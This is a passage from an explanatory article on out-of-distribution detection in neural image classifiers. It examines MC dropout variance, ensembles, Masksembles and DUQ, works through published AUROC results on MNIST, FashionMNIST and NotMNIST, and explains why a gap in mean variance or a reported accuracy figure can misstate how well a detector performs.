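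They also rotated a handwritten 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran each one 100 times through a network trained on MNIST. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For some of the middle images, the probabilities from different passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. This is encouraging because a tilted 1 is an unfamiliar view of a known class, but the experiment used only one digit.

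### What the dropout variance depends on

A direct calculation shows what the dropout spread measures. Take one input $x$, one weight $w$ and a probability $q$ of keeping the input. Modern software usually divides kept values by $q$, so that the average output matches that of the full network. The output of a pass is then $zwx/q$, where $z$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of $z$ is $q(1-q)$, so the variance of the output is

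$$\frac{w^2x^2}{q^2}\,q(1-q) = w^2x^2\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For $w = 2$ and $x = 1$, the dropout variance is 4 when $q = 0.5$ and 0.44 when $q = 0.9$. Unlike the Bayesian variance above, the formula contains no count of training examples and no comparison between $x$ and the training inputs. The training data affect the variance only through the learned value of $w$, so a weight learned from ten examples has the same dropout variance as an equal weight learned from ten million.

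In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, the number of training examples, $N$, affects the appropriate amount of weight decay and therefore the trained weights. It also sets a noise term that Gal and Ghahramani add to the variance of numerical predictions. That term is the same for every input, so it can't help rank one image above another.

MC dropout can still help find OOD images, because a classifier passes its logits through a softmax. Suppose ten active units each change the gap between the logits for "shirt" and "coat" by 1, and $q = 0.5$. Each unit contributes a variance of 1, so the gap has a variance of 10 whichever way the units push. If all ten push towards "shirt", the average gap is 10, and "shirt" has the higher logit in every pass except those that drop all ten units, which are one in 1,024 on average. If five push each way, the average gap is 0. "Shirt" then has the higher logit in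 about 38% of passes, "coat" in another 38%, and the rest are tied.

The passes therefore disagree when an image produces conflicting evidence. A handwritten 7 might well produce it in a network trained on clothes. An ambiguous garment might too, so MC dropout may mix some aleatoric uncertainty into a score meant to exclude it.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, carried out a similar analysis for a layer of $K$ equal weights. They did not rescale the kept values, so with $p$ as the probability of keeping each one the variance is $w^2Kp(1-p)$. If the layer learns to predict a set of numbers with mean $\bar y$ by minimizing squared error, the weights settle at $\bar y/(Kp - p + 1)$, and the variance becomes

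$$\frac{Kp(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{(Kp-p+1)^2}$$

The spread therefore grows with the predicted value, but it does not depend on how many numbers the training set contains or how much they vary.

They checked this with 500 weights and 3,200 training values averaging 10. The values had a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gave a variance of 0.050, and they measured 0.058 and 0.076 on the two datasets. At a rate of 0.5, the formula gave 0.199, and they measured 0.214 and 0.249. Raising the standard deviation tenfold increased the measured variance by less than a third, while raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled it. They did not vary the number of training values, so only the formula supports that part of the claim.

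In Verdoja and Kyrki's tests, small networks with ReLU units behaved much the same way. In one case, the target was constant apart from noise, and the network set its weights to zero and stored the constant in a bias, a number added to the output that dropout does not touch. Dropout then had no active weights to switch off, so the spread disappeared. They conclude that users must tune the dropout rate to match the epistemic uncertainty, and they mention several methods that learn the rate during training.

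### Is it Bayesian at all?

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) goes further and calls the method essentially non-Bayesian. If dropout can switch off each of $P$ weights, it allows at most $2^P$ different networks and gives zero probability to every other setting of the weights. In one test, the data came from a known function with ten weights. MC dropout could produce 1,024 versions of its fitted function, none of which was the true one. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to MC dropout's approximation was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

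The infinite value does not rule out good OOD detection. A detector needs its members to disagree more on unfamiliar images, which they can do even if none of them is the true model. A deep ensemble of five networks puts all its probability on five settings of the weights, so it too would almost certainly miss the true one.

Their other objection, which matters more here, is that MC dropout's approximate posterior has several peaks even when the true posterior has only one, and that the positions of these peaks come from switching weights off, not from the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest a different reading, in which each weight has its own on-off variable. Bayesian inference would use the data to update the probability that each variable is on. MC dropout instead keeps all these probabilities at the value the user chose in advance, so training cannot reduce the randomness where data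 are plentiful or increase it where they are scarce.

### A gap in the training data

If that criticism is right, MC dropout's spread should not widen in a region without training examples. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested this on a wavy curve in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025). They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy points with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, but none between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted three models to these points: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network (one that samples its weights from an approximate posterior) and a network with MC dropout. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

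The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had narrow 95% intervals near the training points and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The MC dropout interval stayed nearly the same width throughout. Repeating the experiment with four random seeds changed the fitted curve but not this pattern. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the middle of the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was no higher there than elsewhere.

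The pattern changed when dropout networks trained from different seeds were combined. Their curves varied most where data were scarce, so the combined interval widened in the gap, much as the Bayesian methods' intervals did. Training without dropout made the resemblance even closer. In this experiment, the useful disagreement came from separate training runs, not from dropout.

These results seem to conflict with the carbon dioxide plots, where the spread did widen. The factor $x^2$ in the dropout variance may explain the difference. Beyond the end of a record, the input keeps growing, and ReLU units can pass that growth on, so the spread widens. TanH units level off, so the spread stays bounded. In a gap in the middle of the data, the inputs are no larger than usual, so this factor does not widen the spread. Seoh also saw the spread grow towards the ends of a fitted curve, but that curve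 was $x^3$, which is largest in magnitude there. Since Verdoja and Kyrki's formula ties the spread to the size of the output, the larger outputs may explain that growth.

All of this evidence comes from regression (predicting a number) on small artificial problems. None of it covers image classification, where the softmax can turn the same spread in the logits into very different amounts of disagreement. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method altogether.

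### Overlapping sub-networks

Dropout passes agree so readily partly because they use many of the same units. In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues built a method that controls this overlap. Ordinary dropout draws a new random mask, or set of units to keep, on every pass. Masksembles fixes a small number of masks before training and reuses them at test time.

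Suppose that a layer has $MS$ units and each mask keeps $M$ of them at random. Two masks then share about $M/S$ units, while together they cover about $2M - M/S$. The overlap, as the ratio of shared units to all units covered, is

$$\frac{M/S}{2M - M/S} = \frac{1}{2S-1}$$

When $S = 1$, the masks are identical and the method reduces to a single network. As $S$ grows, the overlap approaches zero and the masks define almost separate networks, as in a deep ensemble. A dropout layer that keeps each unit with probability $q$ corresponds roughly to $S = 1/q$, which gives an overlap of $q/(2-q)$. The overlap is 33% at a dropout rate of 0.5 and 82% at a rate of 0.1. When Durasov and colleagues tuned MC dropout on CIFAR-10, the best rate was about 0.1.

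They also suspect that dropout training itself makes the passes alike. Because the masks keep changing, each unit must work with every possible combination of the others, which encourages the sub-networks to give similar answers. A fixed set of masks lets the sub-networks specialize. In a toy problem with two classes of points along wavy curves, reducing the overlap between masks made predictions outside the training range steadily less certain and more like those of an ensemble.

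They then compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data and four members for each method:

| Method | AUROC | Size relative to one network | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.91 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| MC dropout | 0.92 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| Masksembles | 0.94 | 2.3 | 16 minutes |
| Deep ensemble | 0.94 | 4 | 40 minutes |

The overlap argument predicts this order, but the differences are small, and four passes are few for MC dropout. The score also appears to be entropy rather than a disagreement score, so part of the gain may come from the averaged prediction being better. The toy problem is clearer evidence that overlap matters.

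### Uncertain at the boundary, confident beyond it

Even a more faithful Bayesian method may not be uncertain about everything unfamiliar. Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, trained several models to separate two clusters of points in a plane, centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere far from the clusters. MC dropout and Bayesian neural networks were uncertain only near the line where the predicted class changes. They made confident predictions for points far out on either side of that line, although the training data contained nothing like those points. Changing the dropout rate, widening the network to 10,000 units and adding layers made no real difference.

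They repeated the test with the handwritten digits 0 and 1. From an image $x^0$ of a 0 and an image $x^1$ of a 1, they made new images

$$t\,x^1 + (1-t)\,x^0$$

with $t$ running from −1 to 2. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two digits, while values outside that range exaggerate one digit and subtract the other. All the methods were uncertain about an even blend. Outside the range, only the Gaussian process was, while MC dropout and the Bayesian networks were confident. One of those networks was trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a costly method that should approximate the posterior more accurately, so dropout's crude approximation can't be the whole explanation.

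The same MC dropout network was much more uncertain about real digits from classes it was not trained on. Its average uncertainty was 0.04 for 0s and 0.02 for 1s, but between 0.33 and 0.50 for the digits 2 to 9. The highest possible value with two classes is 0.69. A real 5 has features of both known digits, or of neither, and may well land near the boundary between them, whereas the artificial images move straight away from that boundary.

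Liu and colleagues measured entropy, not disagreement. Where their models were confident, disagreement must also have been low, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. Their high scores for real digits are less informative, since every pass might have been equally unsure. The Gaussian process was also helped by working on 20 features from a trained neural network instead of raw pixels. They prove that its prediction approaches 50% for each class when the kernel gives a new image low similarity to the training images, but note that it cannot detect OOD images if the kernel overestimates that similarity.

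### What happens far from the data

The confident predictions follow from the way ReLU networks work. For any given image, some units are active and the rest output zero. As long as the same units stay active, the whole network computes one linear formula, with $V$ and $a$ fixed:

$$z = Vx + a$$

The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula. Multiplying an image by an ever larger factor $\alpha$ moves it along a straight ray, and it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the gap between any two logits changes at a constant rate, and the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 100%. If there are two classes and their logits differ by $0.5\alpha$, the higher probability is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$.

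Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. The exceptions are directions in which the leading logits grow at the same rate, so the gap between them does not widen.

Using several members does not solve the problem, because each one settles on its own answer. If five networks all become certain of "shirt", their disagreement falls to zero. If three become certain of "shirt" and two of "coat", the summed variance levels off near 0.48, so an image ten times further out gets practically the same score. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a result of this kind for the predictive variance, mutual information and entropy of ensembles and variational methods. They let a single input feature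 grow without limit and assume, among other conditions, that no entry of $V$ is zero. The uncertainty then converges to a fixed level, which may be no higher than on familiar data.

Pixels can't grow without limit, though. If the software stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a handwritten 7 already contains pixels near 1, and doubling them gives values that the format can't hold. Some of Liu and colleagues' exaggerated digits also fall outside this scale, since their pixel values can range from −1 to 2 at $t = 2$. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that this bound rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Hein and colleagues therefore treat images separately and propose extra training that enforces low confidence away from the training data. For an ordinary ensemble, the theory shows that disagreement need not keep growing with distance,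 but a real 7 may lie well short of the region where the members' predictions settle, and the members may or may not agree about it.

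## What did the experiments on FashionMNIST, MNIST and NotMNIST find?

Some researchers train models on digits (MNIST) and test them on letters (NotMNIST) or clothes (FashionMNIST), while others train on clothes and test on digits. Several of the best-known results appear only as histograms or curves, and most of those plots show the entropy or confidence of the averaged prediction instead of a disagreement score.

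### Training on digits and testing on letters

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained their networks on MNIST and tested them on NotMNIST. Each network had three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. For MC dropout, they added dropout at a rate of 0.1 after each of these layers. They plotted histograms of the predictive entropy for ensembles of different sizes.

On digits, both methods gave low entropy, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose quickly with more members. MC dropout's entropy rose much more slowly and its histogram kept a peak near zero, so the method still labelled some letters as digits with near certainty. Adversarial training made the ensemble's entropy on letters rise slightly faster.

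The histograms show predictive entropy, not variance, so a high value for one letter could mean that the members disagree or that each of them is unsure. The trend across ensemble sizes is more informative. Predictive entropy is the members' average entropy plus the mutual information, which measures their disagreement and is zero for a single network. Because all the members go through the same kind of training, their average entropy on the letters should stay about the same as the ensemble grows, so a rise in predictive entropy must come from disagreement. For example, if single networks had an average entropy of 0.6 nats on the letters and the ensemble's predictive entropy averaged 1.0 nats, the mutual information would average about 0.4 nats. The histograms are thus indirect evidence that the members disagree about letters, although a higher average does not show how many letters a threshold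 would catch.

The comparison may put MC dropout at a slight disadvantage. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues seem to have used as many dropout passes as networks, as they did in their accuracy tests, although an extra pass takes much less compute than an extra network.

They also picked out the letters on which the ensemble's members agreed most and least, using a measure of disagreement proportional to mutual information. The members disagreed most about letters that look unlike any digit, and agreed most about the letter I and some versions of J, which resemble the 1s in the training set.

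This agreement is hard to call a mistake, but it limits the AUROC that any detector can reach on NotMNIST. Suppose one letter in ten is an I, every I scores like a typical digit, and all the other letters score higher than every digit. Each I then scores higher than a random digit half the time, so the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

### How accurate are the confident predictions?

An average entropy says little about what would happen if someone used the system. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore mixed the MNIST and NotMNIST test images and plotted accuracy against confidence. The procedure has four steps:

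1. Average the members' predictions for each image and take the highest class probability as the confidence.
2. Choose a threshold between 0 and 1, and keep only the images whose confidence reaches it.
3. Compute the accuracy on the images that remain, counting every letter as an error because no digit label is right for it.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and draw the curve.

Suppose the mixture contains 10,000 digits and 10,000 letters. At a threshold of 0, the system keeps everything, so its accuracy is at most 50%. At a threshold of 0.9, it might keep 9,500 digits and classify 9,450 of them correctly. If 500 letters also pass the threshold, the accuracy is 9,450 out of 10,000, or 94.5%. If 4,000 letters pass, the accuracy is only 70%. A good curve rises steeply because most of the confident predictions are about digits.

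With MC dropout, accuracy remained low even at high confidence thresholds, because it confidently labeled many letters as digits. The ensembles did much better. Someone who needs a certain accuracy can read off the threshold that achieves it and hand the images below that threshold to a person or another program.

The curve is a limited test of detection. Its height depends on the mix of digits and letters. If the example had only 1,000 letters and 400 passed, the accuracy would be 95.5% instead of 70%, although the detector would be no better. The curve also ignores how many real digits the system rejects, so a very cautious system can look excellent. And it does not test a disagreement score, because confidence comes from the averaged prediction.

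### A less encouraging result on the same letters

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested the same pair of datasets with LeNet, a small convolutional network that scans images with learned filters. Their ensemble had 10 networks. For MC dropout, they averaged 300 passes and applied dropout before each fully connected layer, with a rate chosen by an automatic search. They describe most of the methods they tried as "confidently wrong about completely OOD data" because these methods gave the letters very low entropy and high confidence.

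Stochastic variational inference, which gives every weight its own bell-shaped distribution and adjusts the centre and width of each during training, was the exception. At test time it draws new weights for each pass, and this experiment used 300 passes. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but the highest entropy on letters. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated the digits or moved them sideways, accuracy fell by similar amounts for all the methods, but variational inference gave confident wrong answers less often than the others.

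Ensembles look worse in the results of Ovadia and colleagues than in the earlier results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The earlier networks were fully connected and some had adversarial training, while the later comparison used convolutional networks and an ensemble without adversarial training. Ovadia and colleagues also tried a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units and saw similar trends, so the convolutional design is probably not the whole explanation. The earlier paper also compared ensembles only with MC dropout, so an ensemble would look good even if its entropy on letters was modest.

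Neither paper reports an AUROC for separating the letters from the digits. An ensemble with low entropy on letters might still have a high AUROC if its entropy on digits is even lower. The maximum softmax baseline, for example, ranked NotMNIST images well despite making confident predictions.

Ovadia and colleagues also warn that the methods ranked differently on MNIST than on their other datasets, where ensembles generally did best. The best method for digits may therefore not be the best for other images.

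### Training on clothes and testing on digits

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, trained on FashionMNIST and used MNIST as the OOD set. They chose this pair because earlier work on generative models, which learn what the training images look like, had found it difficult. They call MNIST against NotMNIST "much simpler". The difficulty depends on keeping digits away from the detector until the test. As they note, anyone with examples of both datasets could easily train a classifier to tell them apart.

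Van Amersfoort and colleagues also point out two ways to make the test too easy by accident. The first involves batch normalization, which many networks use to rescale their internal values according to the mean and spread of those values. If the network computes these from the test images, a batch made up only of digits will have unusual values that make it easy to detect. Real systems rarely receive strange images in whole batches, so the researchers used the mean and spread from the training images of clothes. The second is to scale the pixels of the two datasets differently, so they applied the same scaling to both.

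With three-layer convolutional networks, a single network reached an AUROC of 0.843, and training and running an ensemble of five raised this by less than 0.02, to 0.861. The ensemble's score was the entropy of its averaged output, at least in the toy example where the paper describes it. The paper's proposed method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), reached 0.955 with one network and one pass per image.

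### How DUQ works

DUQ does not measure disagreement. It represents each image as a list of numbers, called features, and checks how close these are to a typical point, or centroid, for each class. For class $c$ it computes

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features, $W_c$ is a table of weights for class $c$, $e_c$ is the class centroid and $n$ is the number of entries in the centroid. The length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. van Amersfoort and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.1$, so an average squared distance of 0.001 gives a value of 0.95, 0.01 gives 0.61 and 0.1 gives 0.007. The model predicts the class with the highest value, and the image counts as unfamiliar if that value is low.

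During training, the loss pushes $K_c$ towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others. Each centroid is a moving average of the features of its class. Unlike softmax probabilities, the $K_c$ values do not have to add up to 1, so a handwritten 7 can be far from all ten centroids.

The method fails if the network gives the 7 the same features as a trouser, a problem that van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. Ordinary training does little to prevent it, because a classifier can ignore anything that does not help it separate the known classes. In their example, the label depends only on the sign of one input, so the network may ignore a second input even when it jumps to 1,000 after staying near zero throughout training. That jump probably deserves a warning if the second input is a medical measurement, but probably not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

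To keep the network sensitive to changes in the image, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the pixels. The penalty pulls the gradient's length towards 1, so the output should neither ignore such changes nor react too sharply. The paper calls its explanation of why this works speculative, since the network could still ignore some kinds of change.

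They chose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, by measuring how well DUQ separated clothes from NotMNIST letters, so they had tuned the detector on the letters but not on the digits. At the best setting, 0.05, the AUROC was 0.946 on letters and 0.955 on digits. Without the penalty, it was 0.933 and 0.948, so most of DUQ's advantage over the ensemble on these datasets comes from measuring distance to the centroids. The penalty mattered much more in their experiments on colour photographs, where it also lengthened each of DUQ's training epochs from 27 seconds to 103, compared with 105 for an ensemble of five.

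They also compared the methods on a mixture of clothes and digits, rejecting the most uncertain images first and measuring accuracy on the rest. Every digit counts as an error, as in the accuracy-against-confidence curve, but here the horizontal axis is the share of images rejected, so the plot shows how much each method must reject to reach a given accuracy. Before any rejection, the ensemble is slightly ahead. It classifies 93.6% of clothes correctly and DUQ 92.4%, which become 46.8% and 46.2% on the mixture because half of it is digits. DUQ overtook the ensemble as the rejections began to remove digits.

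DUQ's score has its own weakness, which is that it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A garment that falls between the centroids for shirt and coat can also be some distance from both, and van Amersfoort and colleagues have no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A good result for DUQ shows that one network can detect digits well, but it doesn't show how well an ensemble would do with a disagreement score instead of entropy.

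### Testing variance and mutual information

Sale and colleagues ran that test. They trained ensembles of five convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and used MNIST and KMNIST as OOD sets. They repeated the experiment five times and report the average AUROC for three disagreement scores:

| Score | AUROC on MNIST | AUROC on KMNIST |
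|---|---|---|
| Summed variance | 0.882 | 0.959 |
| Class-by-class mutual information | 0.894 | 0.967 |
| Mutual information | 0.895 | 0.969 |

Mutual information did slightly better than variance on both datasets. On MNIST the gap between the two scores was 0.013, smaller than the standard deviation across runs of about 0.017. Both scores use the same predictions, so mutual information could still have been ahead in every run, but the averages don't show whether it was. The advantage is clearer on KMNIST, where the gap was 0.010 and the standard deviations were 0.004 and 0.005.

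The choice of OOD set mattered far more than the choice of score. Every score had an AUROC more than 0.07 higher on Japanese characters than on digits. Both sets are handwritten and neither looks like clothing to a person, so it would have been hard to predict which one the ensemble would detect more easily. The theoretical properties of variance, such as its independence from where the members' probabilities are centred, did not improve detection.

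The experiment shows that disagreement can separate clothes from digits fairly well. It does not compare disagreement with a single-network baseline or with predictive entropy, so it does not show how much worse the separation would be with one network.

### What happens with little training data?

All these networks had tens of thousands of training images, which many real projects lack. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) trained classifiers on only 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. The out-of-distribution images came from FashionMNIST, KMNIST, NotMNIST and Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

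The experiments used versions of LeNet trained with variational inference, rather than deep ensembles or MC dropout. Variational inference was the method that did best on letters in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison. For each prediction, the experiments drew 500 sets of weights and treated them as the members of an ensemble, using the same formula for mutual information. The results therefore show how well disagreement can detect out-of-distribution images when the members are suitable, but they may not carry over to deep ensembles or dropout.

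On NotMNIST, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.85 with 500 training digits, 0.90 with 1,000 and 0.93 with 5,000. The softmax entropy of an ordinary LeNet reached 0.54, 0.66 and 0.82, so with 500 digits it could hardly distinguish letters from digits.

Part of this advantage comes from better classification. With 500 training digits, the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of test digits correctly and the ordinary one 84.2%. With 5,000, the accuracies were closer, at 97.9% and 97.0%, but mutual information was still ahead by 0.10 on letters and 0.15 on clothes, so better classification doesn't explain the whole advantage.

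The ordinary network's results on Omniglot were erratic. Its AUROC was 0.15 with 500 training digits, 0.86 with 1,000 and 0.72 with 5,000. An AUROC of 0.15 is much worse than guessing and means the network was usually more certain about Omniglot characters than about real digits. Raina and Schmah don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so these large jumps are a reason to treat the smaller differences in their results with caution.

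They also report FPR95 with the roles reversed, as the share of digits flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. With 5,000 training digits, catching 95% of NotMNIST letters with mutual information meant flagging 27% of digits, and catching 95% of clothes meant flagging 21%. For the ordinary network, the shares were 61% and 71%. Few users would accept a system that flags more than a quarter of ordinary digits, even with an AUROC of 0.93.

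Predictive entropy from the same Bayesian networks did about as well as mutual information. It scored slightly higher in most of the twelve comparisons, but mutual information scored much higher in one, KMNIST with 500 training digits (0.86 against 0.75).

Scores based on logits often did better than both. One averages each logit over the 500 sets of weights and flags the image if the highest average is low. With 5,000 training digits, it reached 0.98 on clothes, while mutual information reached 0.94. This fits the earlier point that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. But the level is not reliable by itself. In the ordinary network, the highest logit gave an AUROC of 0.83 on clothes and 0.59 on Omniglot.

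Valdenegro-Toro ran a similar experiment in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (2021), with FashionMNIST as the training set and MNIST as the OOD set. He varied the training set from 1 to 5,000 images per class and repeated each setting five times. The methods included ensembles of five networks, MC dropout with 50 passes, DUQ and an ordinary network, all with the same convolutional design. He used predictive entropy and maximum probability as detection scores.

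For the methods that estimate uncertainty from predictions, detection improved as the training set grew. A possible reason comes from another test, which measured how well the uncertainty separated the training clothes from the test clothes, which come from the same source. With few training images, the two were easy to tell apart because the network was uncertain about any garment it had not been trained on. With more images, the AUROC fell towards 0.5. A network trained on only one coat may be almost as uncertain about a different coat as about a handwritten 7. More training images make the network more certain about new clothes, which makes the 7 easier to detect.

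More epistemic uncertainty may not always mean better detection. When the training set is small, many different networks are plausible, so ensemble members may disagree about almost everything, including images that the detector should accept.

### Comparing the figures

The table lists the AUROC figures that are closest to being comparable. The column headings from MNIST to NotMNIST name the OOD set. The table omits MC dropout because the studies that tested it on these datasets published their detection results as plots.

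| Training images | Method and score | MNIST | FashionMNIST | KMNIST | NotMNIST | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Single network | 0.843 | – | – | – | van Amersfoort and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | Ensemble of 5, predictive entropy | 0.861 | – | – | – | van Amersfoort and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | DUQ, distance to nearest centroid | 0.955 | – | – | 0.946 | van Amersfoort and colleagues |
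| FashionMNIST | Ensemble of 5, variance | 0.882 | – | 0.959 | – | Sale and colleagues |
| FashionMNIST | Ensemble of 5, mutual information | 0.895 | – | 0.969 | – | Sale and colleagues |
| 5,000 MNIST digits | Single network, entropy | – | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.825 | Raina and Schmah |
| 5,000 MNIST digits | Variational inference, predictive entropy | – | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.932 | Raina and Schmah |
| 5,000 MNIST digits | Variational inference, mutual information | – | 0.938 | 0.951 | 0.929 | Raina and Schmah |

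Detection should be harder after training on FashionMNIST than after training on MNIST. Almost every MNIST digit is easy to classify, so a well-trained network gives most of them an uncertainty score near zero, and an unfamiliar image stands out even with a moderate score. Many FashionMNIST test garments are ambiguous and can score as high as an unfamiliar digit. Suppose that 80% of garments score lower than every digit, while the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as the digits. The AUROC is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, however high the digits score. This should affect disagreement scores less than predictive entropy, since ambiguity is aleatoric, but separately trained networks may still disagree about ambiguous garments because they place the boundary between shirts and coats slightly differently.

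The figures fit this explanation only loosely. Mutual information reached 0.895 at detecting digits after training on clothes, and 0.938 at detecting clothes after training on far fewer images of digits. With KMNIST as the OOD set, training on clothes gave the higher score, at 0.969 against 0.951 for training on digits. KMNIST's Japanese characters look more like digits than clothes, so they are closer to the training images when those are digits. The results also give little support to the claim that MNIST against NotMNIST is much simpler than FashionMNIST against MNIST. A single network reached 0.843 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's single network reached 0.85 on MNIST against NotMNIST.

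None of these studies ran both directions with the same networks, so the effect of direction cannot be separated from the effects of other differences between the studies. The network alone can matter a good deal. van Amersfoort and colleagues cite another group's score of 0.839 for an ensemble trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, and they attribute the difference from their own 0.861 to network design. That difference of 0.022 is larger than the 0.018 that their own ensemble gained over a single network.

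The gain is also about the size of the variation between runs in Sale and colleagues' experiment. Their 0.895 with mutual information and van Amersfoort and colleagues' 0.861 with predictive entropy don't establish that mutual information is the better score, because the two groups also used different networks and training schedules. Raina and Schmah's figure is harder still to compare with either, because the size of the training set also differed, and that alone moved the AUROC on NotMNIST from 0.85 to 0.93.

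*Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also lists 0.861 for deep ensembles on FashionMNIST against MNIST. This is almost certainly the measurement by van Amersfoort and colleagues rather than a replication, because the paper takes some of its results from them and the two figures match to the third decimal.

To rank the methods fairly, one group would have to test them all with the same network, training images and score. Valdenegro-Toro came closest to doing this, and no method clearly beat the others across his training set sizes. Ensembles did well on accuracy and calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match the actual error rate), but other methods did better in some of the detection tests. His MC dropout network had only one dropout layer, just before the output, so we can learn little from even this comparison about dropout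 applied throughout the network.

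## What do a variance gap and an accuracy figure say about detection?

Researchers sometimes summarize an experiment by reporting accuracy or by showing that the average variance is higher on OOD images than on ID images. Neither result shows how many OOD images a detector would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Three figures called accuracy

"Accuracy" can refer to at least three measurements:

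| Figure | Images | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | ID test images | The right class |
| Accuracy among confident answers | A mixture of ID and OOD images, without the low-confidence ones | The right class, so every OOD image is an error |
| Detection accuracy | A mixture of ID and OOD images | The right decision, ID or OOD |

An ensemble's reported accuracy on FashionMNIST, such as 93%, is usually its classification accuracy. This doesn't measure detection because it is computed without OOD images. It would still be 93% if the members agreed about every handwritten 7, in which case their disagreement couldn't be used to detect those images as OOD.

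A more accurate classifier is not always a better detector. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) compared two network designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The ResNets classified images more accurately, but several detection scores, including the maximum softmax probability, worked better with the VGG networks.

Accuracy among confident answers does include OOD images, but as the mixture of digits and letters showed, it depends on the share of OOD images and doesn't measure how many ID images the system rejects.

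Detection accuracy is closer to what a user wants to know, but it depends on the mix of images and the threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, note that some papers report the best accuracy at any threshold, while others use the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* uses the 95% threshold, at which its baseline detector accepts 34.7% of OOD images. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, that detector's error rate would be the average of 5% and 34.7%, or about 20%, which gives an accuracy of about 80%. With nine ID images for every OOD image, the same detector would have an error rate of about 8% and an accuracy of about 92%.

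### A large gap between the means

Suppose that an ensemble's predictive variance takes only two values:

| Images | Share with variance 0.10 | Share with variance 0.001 | Mean variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 5% | 95% | 0.006 |
| OOD | 40% | 60% | 0.041 |

The mean variance is almost seven times as high for OOD images. However, a threshold between the two values misses the 60% of OOD images that have the same low variance as most ID images, and it flags 5% of the ID images.

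When one OOD image and one ID image are drawn at random, the OOD image has the higher variance 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of the time, and the two tie 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 59% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.38 + 0.59/2 = 0.675.

Other detectors with nearly the same means could be much better or much worse. If every ID image had a variance of 0.006 and every OOD image had 0.041, the AUROC would be 1. If the ID variances stayed the same but 10% of OOD images had a variance of 0.40 and the rest had 0.0001, that 10% would keep the OOD mean at about 0.04 and produce the whole gap, but the AUROC would be 0.1, far worse than guessing.

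### When OOD images are rare

Suppose the first detector (AUROC 0.675) receives 10,000 images, 1% of them OOD. It flags 40 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so only 40 of its 535 flags, or 7.5%, are correct. Its detection accuracy is about 94.5%, compared with 99% for a program that never flags anything.

More generally, if a share $\pi$ of the images are OOD and the detector flags a share $t$ of OOD images and $f$ of ID images, the share of flags that are right is

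$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $t$ is 0.40 and $f$ is 0.05. The table shows how the same detector looks with different mixes:

| Share of OOD images | Flags that are right | Detection accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
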